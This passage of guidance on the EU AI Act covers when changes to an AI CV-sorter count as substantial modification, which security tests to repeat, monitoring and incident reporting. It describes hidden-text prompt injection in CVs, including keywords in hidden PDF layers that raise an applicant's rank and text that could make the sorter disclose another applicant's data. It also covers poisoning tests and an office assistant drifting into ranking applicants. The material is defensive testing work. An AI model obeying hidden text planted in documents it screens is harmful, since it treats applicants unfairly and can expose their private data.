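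The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026.

### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV.

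The CV sorter does not learn while in use, so this exception does not cover it directly. But the definition in Article 3(23) leaves out any change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns. The firm's reading follows the plain words of the definition, but it is not certain to prevail, because an authority could object that this makes the exception unnecessary.

Under Recital 128, the provider should have assessed the planned changes as well as described them. The firm can test yearly retraining in advance by training copies of the model on data from earlier years. But it cannot assess a model that its supplier has not built, so a clause allowing "any future model version" would probably not count as a planned change.

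An entry for the retraining could read:

> Planned change 2 is yearly retraining. Each January we fine-tune the same base model on the last twelve months of applications, with the same settings. The intended purpose, system prompt, parser and tools do not change. For the initial assessment, we rehearsed this with applications from 2025 and 2026, and both versions passed. Before each release, we repeat all tests that involve the model, using cases that the developers have not seen. Every security test must meet its original pass mark. Agreement with recruiters may fall by at most two percentage points from version 2.5.0. We also compare shortlisting rates by sex and age against the limits in Test 15. We test one retrained version a year. If it fails, the current version stays in use.

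The entry compares each new version with 2.5.0, not with the version before it. Otherwise, four updates could each lower agreement by 1.5 points, which is within the limit, and together lower it by six. Schnurr suggests a similar safeguard for unplanned updates, a periodic check on whether many small changes add up to a substantial one, though this would increase the compliance burden.

The limit of one version a year prevents the firm from testing candidates until one passes. A sorter whose true attack success rate is exactly 2% has about a 4% chance of passing a test that allows at most three successful attacks in 400. If the firm tested ten such versions, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three.

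### Which tests to repeat

| Change | Tests to run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier offers a new model version | All that involve the model | The new model may react differently to the same text |
| The firm rewrites the system prompt | Part: clean rankings, hidden text, prompt disclosure, misuse | The training data and model files are the same, so results on poisoning still hold |
| The sorter gains a tool, such as a calendar | All, plus new tests for each action | An attack can now do something other than change a rank |
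| The firm fine-tunes the model on new applications | All, including poisoning and membership inference | The new records may contain poison, and the model may leak them |
| The chain uses the sorter for warehouse jobs | Part: clean rankings, hidden text and bias, with new CVs | The existing cases cover only shop jobs |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Part: the new attack only. Record only, if it cannot reach the sorter | Results for the old attacks still hold |
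| The parser gets a minor update | Record only, if the parser extracts the same text from every stored CV. Otherwise, the hidden-text tests | The model receives the same input as before |

The harness can check the last case with little computation by comparing fingerprints of the extracted text. It should do this for clean CVs as well as doctored ones.

Whether a firm must retest a system is a separate question from whether the system needs a new conformity assessment. A newly published attack does not change the system, so it cannot be a substantial modification, but Article 9 still requires the firm to deal with the risk. Giving the system a new tool normally raises both questions, because it adds a function the firm never assessed.

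Warehouse jobs are a borderline case. Schnurr considers moving a system from one use listed in Annex III to another a substantial modification, but finds the law unclear on extending a system within the same listed use. The firm described the sorter's purpose as ranking applications for shop jobs, so on a literal reading, adding warehouse jobs changes the purpose it assessed. A broader description would have avoided the problem, but the firm would then have had to test the sorter for every kind of job before release.

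### When the replacement model fails

In October 2028, the supplier announces that it will withdraw the sorter's model and offers a newer version. The firm runs the hidden-keyword test with the new model on 400 previously unused cases, and nine attacks succeed. The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3.9%, so the sorter fails its 2% pass mark.

Nine successes are not significantly more than the old version's three (*p* ≈ 0.14, Fisher's exact test), but the new version still fails because the pass mark limits its own success rate. Combining the two runs would not help, because they tested different versions and even 12 successes in 800 would give an upper bound of about 2.4%.

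The firm should then take these steps.

1. Keep the old model in use while the supplier still offers it, and do not release the new version. The notice period in the supply contract is valuable here.
2. If the supplier has already switched models, take corrective action at once. Article 20 requires this when a provider has reason to consider that a released system does not comply. The firm must repair, disable, withdraw or recall the sorter, as appropriate, and inform the chain. It could switch off the shortlist and have recruiters read every CV until the repair is ready. If the fault poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must also inform the market surveillance authority.
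3. Sign and file the failed report, then look for the cause. Suppose seven of the nine successful CVs had their keywords in a hidden layer of the PDF. The log shows that the parser always passed this text on, but that the old model gave it little weight.
4. Repair the sorter, for instance by deleting any text that does not appear on the visible page.
5. Run the full test again with 400 new cases, because the developers have now read the failures. One success would give an upper bound of about 1.2%, which passes.
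6. Repeat the other tests that involve the model, and check that the repair does not delete honest applicants' text.
7. Carry out a new conformity assessment. The firm did not plan this model replacement in its initial assessment, and the first result shows that the change can affect compliance. For the sorter, this means repeating the three checks of internal control and signing a new declaration of conformity.

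If step 7 is not complete by the supplier's deadline, the firm has no version it can properly offer and should suspend the sorter. The firm can reduce this risk by testing a second supplier's model in advance.

### Monitoring after release

The firm will notice some of these changes only if it looks for them. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, so that they can check whether it still complies. The technical documentation must include a plan for this monitoring.

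The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The original Act would have made a template binding, but the amending law makes it voluntary so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation (recital 41). The firm can therefore write its plan now and compare it with the template later.

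For the sorter, the plan could include the following signals.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of 100 fixed CVs, which the firm submits every week | They move further than repeated runs normally do | Ask the supplier whether it changed the model, and rerun the hidden-text tests |
| CVs that the hidden-text check stops | 16 or more in a month | Read them, and test any new trick |
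| Shortlisted CVs with skills that recruiters cannot see on the page | Any | Save the CV and turn it into a test case |
| Published attacks on CV screening or on the sorter's model | Any that could reach the sorter | Decide within two weeks whether to test it |

The trigger of 16 is based on the check stopping all of the roughly 100 CVs with hidden text that the firm expects each year. That is about eight a month if applications are spread evenly, and chance alone would produce 16 or more in a month only about once in seven years. The firm chose its pass mark on the basis that about two undeserved shortlist places a year were acceptable, so it has to reconsider that choice if twice as many applicants cheat. A higher count does not invalidate the measured success rate for known tricks.

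Monitoring should also cover other AI systems that supply the sorter's input. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the provider of the first system recalibrates it, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The tests of the alarm system are then out of date.

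### Turning serious incidents into test cases

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Shortlisting an undeserving applicant would rarely qualify. But if hidden text made the sorter reveal another applicant's disability, the firm would probably have to report the disclosure as a breach of data protection law.

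The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for widespread infringements or disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the amended Article 75, providers supervised by the AI Office report to that office instead.

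The provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The firm should therefore copy the version sheet, the CV, the retrieved data and the relevant operating log before anyone starts a repair. If it must stop the sorter immediately, it can switch off access without changing the software.

The firm can then reproduce the failure on an isolated copy with invented applicants, and build new cases from it as it would from a red-team finding. It should also find out why the existing tests missed the problem. If the risk file had no entry for this harm, the firm needs to add one and set a pass mark for it. If the sorter had passed a test for this harm, the test probably differed from real use, and other results from the same harness may be wrong for the same reason.

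### Systems already on the market

A system released before the high-risk duties apply is exempt under Article 111(2) until its design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the amending law, releasing one unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the firm had lawfully supplied the sorter to one customer in November 2027, it could keep supplying that type and model to others without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stayed the same.

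The exemption gives companies a reason to release systems early and then leave them unchanged. This advantage may not last long for a system built on a rented model, because the supplier will eventually withdraw that model. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so replacing the model would probably end the exemption, while a minor security update would not. The company would then need a complete set of tests and documents, because it would have no earlier assessment with results to reuse. It is better to prepare them before the supplier announces a withdrawal.

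### Whether the Act suits systems that keep changing

All these rules compare a changed system with one that the provider assessed earlier. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) argues that applying them requires judging whether an updated system is still the same one. Its example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system on new data through overnight updates over about a month, and adds fairness limits and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians no longer regard it as the system that passed the assessment.

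Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps the same function, the same set of requirements for working properly, and the same overall level of meeting them. Under this proposal, the hospital system is no longer the same unless the provider had planned its changes to the requirements. The proposal is useful because it makes providers state purposes and requirements that someone can check. Its weakness for security testing is that the overall level combines many qualities into one measure. Better accuracy could offset weaker resistance to hidden text, so the firm should keep a separate pass mark for each.

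The same problem arises with two copies of a system. Ferrario finds no auditable rule in the Act for deciding when evidence about one copy also holds for another. If a second supermarket chain uses the sorter with its own skills list and system prompt, the firm can reuse a test result only if those differences could not affect the attack tested.

A stronger objection is that an agent's behaviour can change without any update, because the agent may store notes from each task and use them in the next. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also cite earlier legal research which found that agents fit poorly with the Act's assumptions that products are separate, risks are stable and companies have fixed roles.

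The Act allows for change, since it permits planned learning and requires monitoring throughout a system's life. A provider can make much of an agent's drift traceable. For the version of the sorter that books interviews, the firm could fix the list of tools, enforce permissions outside the model, and save a copy of the agent's memory every month. It could then run the test battery on both that copy and a fresh agent. If attacks succeed more often against the agent with six months of memory, the firm can clear the memory or limit what the agent stores. A provider that cannot trace the drift at all has no evidence that its agent still complies, and the law can reasonably keep such an agent out of hiring.

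That reply does not cover agents that nobody assessed as high-risk. Schnurr discusses general-purpose agents that begin to contribute to high-risk tasks although nobody decided to use them that way. For example, an AI office assistant with access to a company's email might start ranking job applicants because a manager asked it to tidy the inbox. The employer has no earlier assessment to compare this use with, and Schnurr considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases. Until the Commission clarifies who is responsible, an employer can block the assistant's access to applicants' files and search its logs for tasks of this kind.
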